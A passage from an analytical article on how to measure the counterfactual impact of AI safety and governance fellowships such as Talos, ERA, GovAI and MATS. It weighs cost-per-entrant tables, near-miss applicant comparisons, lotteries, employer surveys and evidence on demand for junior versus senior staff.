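| 30% | 20 | €125,000 | €52,500 |
| 50% | 10 | €250,000 | €105,000 |
| 60% | 5 | €500,000 | €210,000 |

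A junior fellow probably costs between €21,000, counting only the summit and a placement, and €50,000, if the Policy Leaders Programme and other work are included. Conrad's figures for 2025 imply a higher cost, roughly $73,000 to $83,000 per fellow.

The cost doubles when the share of fellows who would have entered the field anyway rises from 30% to 50%, and doubles again when it rises to 60%. A funder whose estimate of that share is off by ten percentage points could therefore be wrong about the cost by a factor of two. Asking alumni whether the fellowship "possibly" made a difference isn't precise enough to estimate the share.

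The calculation also assumes that each added entrant's job would otherwise have gone unfilled or to someone who contributed nothing. If half of the 20 people in the second row took jobs that equally good candidates would have filled, and those candidates then left the field, the fellowship would have added only 10 people, at a cost of €250,000 each instead of €125,000.

The table, however, leaves out the benefit of fellows entering the field sooner. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that his programme mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety faster, including people who would have got there eventually. If the 15 fellows in the second row who would have entered anyway start six months sooner, they add 7.5 years of work, compared with 60 years from the 20 new people over their first three years. In the third row, the same assumption gives 12.5 years from earlier starts and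 30 from new people.

Speed therefore matters most when a fellowship changes few people's careers and the important decisions about AI will be made soon. But a gain of six months may be optimistic. Only 10% of MATS alumni said the programme had brought their publication forward by more than that, and another 14% said by one to six months.

### Following people who just missed a place

Applicants who nearly got in are a much better comparison group than the general public. ETF Evaluation Academy's *Quasi-experimental designs*, a set of British government training slides, uses the example of a training programme that admits everyone who scores at least 50 out of 100. People who score 48 or 49 are probably very similar to those who score 50 or 51. If 60% of those just above the line later work in the field, compared with 45% of those just below it, the programme probably accounts for most of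 the difference. Evaluators call this a regression discontinuity design because they plot outcomes against scores and look for a jump at the cut-off.

The method suits these fellowships because they reject most applicants and selectors can't rank the borderline ones reliably. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers out of ten, and rated them again later. The average rating changed by only 0.05, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, so the early ratings were often off by a point or more. Two applicants half a point apart could easily have been ranked in the opposite order later.

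Thomas-Walters proposes checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. A programme could find most of this on LinkedIn without a survey. It would first need past applicants' consent, or a documented legal justification, because they gave their information to apply for a fellowship, not to take part in a study.

Small cohorts are the main practical obstacle. A study would need about 24 people on each side of the cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 30%, as in the second row of the table, at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 93 on each side to detect a difference between 70% and 50%, and more for a full regression discontinuity analysis. If Talos, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal each contributed the ten people closest to the cut-off on each side from two rounds a year, they would have 80 a year in each group. They could run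 the simpler comparison after little more than a year of recruitment, plus the time it takes for careers to develop.

The results would also need careful interpretation, because rejected applicants often do something similar elsewhere. In 2023 ERA passed some of its candidates on to other fellowships, including CHERI's and an earlier version of MATS. If those people did just as well as ERA's fellows, ERA's effect would look like zero even if fellowships in general made a large difference. A funder could rely on that result when deciding whether to pay for more places at ERA, but would be misled by it when deciding whether to support fellowships at all.

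Someone from ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, raised a different objection, that comparing the 15th and 16th applicants would not show how a course affects its best participants. ML4Good runs a course of about 15 people mostly for the best three, whom it expects to achieve more than the other 12 combined. When another reader made a similar point about exceptional fellows, Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so a programme may make its biggest difference near the cut-off.

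That reply is reasonable if the question is only who gets a job. It is weaker if a fellowship helps outstanding people choose better research questions or start an organisation, because they might have entered the field anyway but achieved much less. A programme can follow people near the cut-off to learn whether to add five places, but this can't show what it does for its best fellows.

### Choosing some fellows by lottery

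A lottery would give a clearer answer. A programme with 30 places could admit its 20 strongest applicants as usual, then draw the other ten at random from the next 20, so that only chance determined which of those 20 got in.

In similar research, two programmes that help people find jobs in the technology industry had too many applicants, so researchers admitted people at random. One programme paired job-seekers with experienced professionals and raised the share who found a technology job within four months from 29% to 42%. The other raised it from 20% to 29%. Neither effect faded over a year.

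The mentoring programme clearly worked, yet about seven in ten of its successful participants would have found a job without it. Nobody could have known this from the 42% success rate alone. The share could easily be as high for a fellowship that reports a 70% success rate, but it could also be much lower, because AI governance has fewer jobs and fewer obvious ways in.

Kidd objected that MATS can't wait 6 to 18 months for results when very powerful AI may be only a few years away, and that its mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with. The second objection also applies to Pivotal, where people apply to individual mentors. It is weaker for Talos, where fellows mostly take the same course until hosts start choosing people for placements.

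The programme could run as normal with a lottery for the last few places while the evaluator waited. If its ranking of those 20 people was mostly luck, it would lose very little by choosing among them at random. Some rejected applicants would find the lottery unfair, so the programme should explain it before they apply.

### Asking applicants about their alternatives

In 2023, ERA considered a much simpler method, asking applicants what they would do that summer if rejected. It decided against this because applicants might pretend to have worse options to look more deserving. Delaney still wondered whether giving places to people without other great options would increase ERA's counterfactual impact.

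ERA was right to worry that the question would reward dishonesty. It could also lead ERA to choose people who had no other offers because they were weaker. ERA's influence on an applicant's career depends on whether their alternative lies inside the field. Someone who would otherwise go to GovAI will probably work on AI governance whatever ERA decides, while someone who would otherwise take an excellent offer from a bank may never do so. If ERA favoured people with poor alternatives, it would turn away the applicant with the bank offer, who might be the one it could influence most.

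ERA could avoid the incentive by asking after it has made its decisions, when the answers can no longer affect anyone's chances. Six months later, it could send every interviewee, including those it rejected, the same short survey asking what they had done since. The answers would help to show what kinds of applicant rarely enter the field without a place. Some people ERA rejected would ignore the survey, though a small payment might persuade more of them to reply.

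### What employers said about Talos

Employers can help with the other half of the problem, which is whether they would otherwise have hired somebody equally good. Talos Network told donors that in a 2025 survey, AI safety organisations had ranked it the second-best source of AI policy talent in the world, and described this as independent validation of its success.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours ran the survey, which 38 leaders of AI safety organisations answered. The ranking in its *Survey results* is based on a question about the best ways to gain skills, not about where employers find their staff. BlueDot's courses come first, followed by the Talos Fellowship, MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. All four European programmes are among the six listed, but the list doesn't separate policy from technical work, and MATS trains mainly technical researchers.

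The charity says respondents mentioned each of these programmes "multiple times" but doesn't give the number. With 38 respondents, only a few mentions might separate second place from sixth. Talos may have seen fuller results, including a separate ranking for policy. Unless 80,000 Hours publishes them, the survey supports only the claim that employers recommend Talos as preparation. Employers have some reason to be honest about this, since hiring badly trained people hurts them. But some of the 38 may run organisations that receive Talos fellows without paying their salaries.

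The same survey contains better evidence for Talos. Respondents found it hard to hire both European citizens who know about AI safety and people with policy experience. If a think tank or the AI Office struggles to find such people, a Talos fellow is less likely to displace an equally good candidate. Talos's preference for EU citizens would then have an advantage beyond access to Commission jobs. GovAI draws applicants from around the world, so the next person on an employer's list may be nearly as good as a GovAI fellow.

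Difficulty filling jobs is only indirect evidence that fellowships change who enters the field, because employers may still fill those jobs well in the end. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, as soon as they hire a programme's alumnus, who else reached the final stage and what they would have done if the alumnus hadn't applied. Talos could start with its host organisations. Its 58 successful alumni would be much less impressive if most hosts named a runner-up they would gladly have hired. If most said they would have left the job open, that would be good evidence that Talos made a difference.

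### Whether employers need more juniors

Most fellowships train people near the start of their careers, but many employers are short of experienced staff. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many said they lacked senior researchers to supervise juniors, so they hired only people who needed little supervision. Organisations also expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI systems take over more of it.

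The supply of juniors is growing quickly. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. If employers can supervise only a fraction of them, training one more may just change who gets hired.

MATS mostly asked about technical work, however, and acknowledges that it did fewer interviews on governance. The governance employers it spoke to wanted people who understand policy and have worked in government. They said that many technically strong candidates don't know how institutions make decisions, and that much of that knowledge comes only from working inside them. They considered working in a real policy process far more valuable than completing a policy project in isolation.

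This favours Talos's placements over research fellowships in which people rarely meet officials. But MATS's examples include congressional offices, so at least some of the advice concerns Washington. Working at a think tank is also only partly a substitute for working in a ministry.

Job adverts cover more employers but have a similar gap. The 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security between March 2023 and March 2026. About 24% asked for policy skills, 43% for research skills and 11% for both. Public institutions posted 386 of these jobs, but 215 were at Britain's AI Security Institute and only a few were in the EU. The adverts therefore provide little information about the European institutions where Talos most wants to place people. They also do not show which jobs employers failed to fill, and they probably miss many senior posts that organisations fill privately.

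The employers who answered 80,000 Hours were more encouraging about juniors. They thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty to start making an impact in AI policy, and that a course or fellowship could then teach people enough about AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict MATS's interviewees, since someone with two years in a ministry is still junior but needs much less supervision than a new graduate. Such a person may be the best candidate for a short fellowship. A graduate who completes Talos and a six-month placement would still have less experience than that, and would need another job before employers considered them ready.

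Respondents also struggled to find good chiefs of staff, which supports GovAI's decision to start its Applied Track. Programmes that mainly teach research do little to ease that shortage.

Finding senior people may not be the only difficulty in recruiting them. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 article about how people enter the field, draws on 25 interviews, including 18 with experienced professionals who were making substantial efforts to join it. Eighteen people are too few to show how large the supply is, but their efforts suggest that some employers who want experienced staff could look harder at people from other industries.

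Talos Network now sees a shortage of organisations as well as people. In a 2026 job advert, it called Europe's AI governance field "still thin" and described a pilot that will give fellows funding and support to found new organisations. If jobs are scarcer than candidates, one successful founder could do more for the field than several extra fellows, because a new think tank creates jobs that would not otherwise exist. But it would also need experienced people to run it and supervise junior staff, and employers already find such people the hardest to hire.
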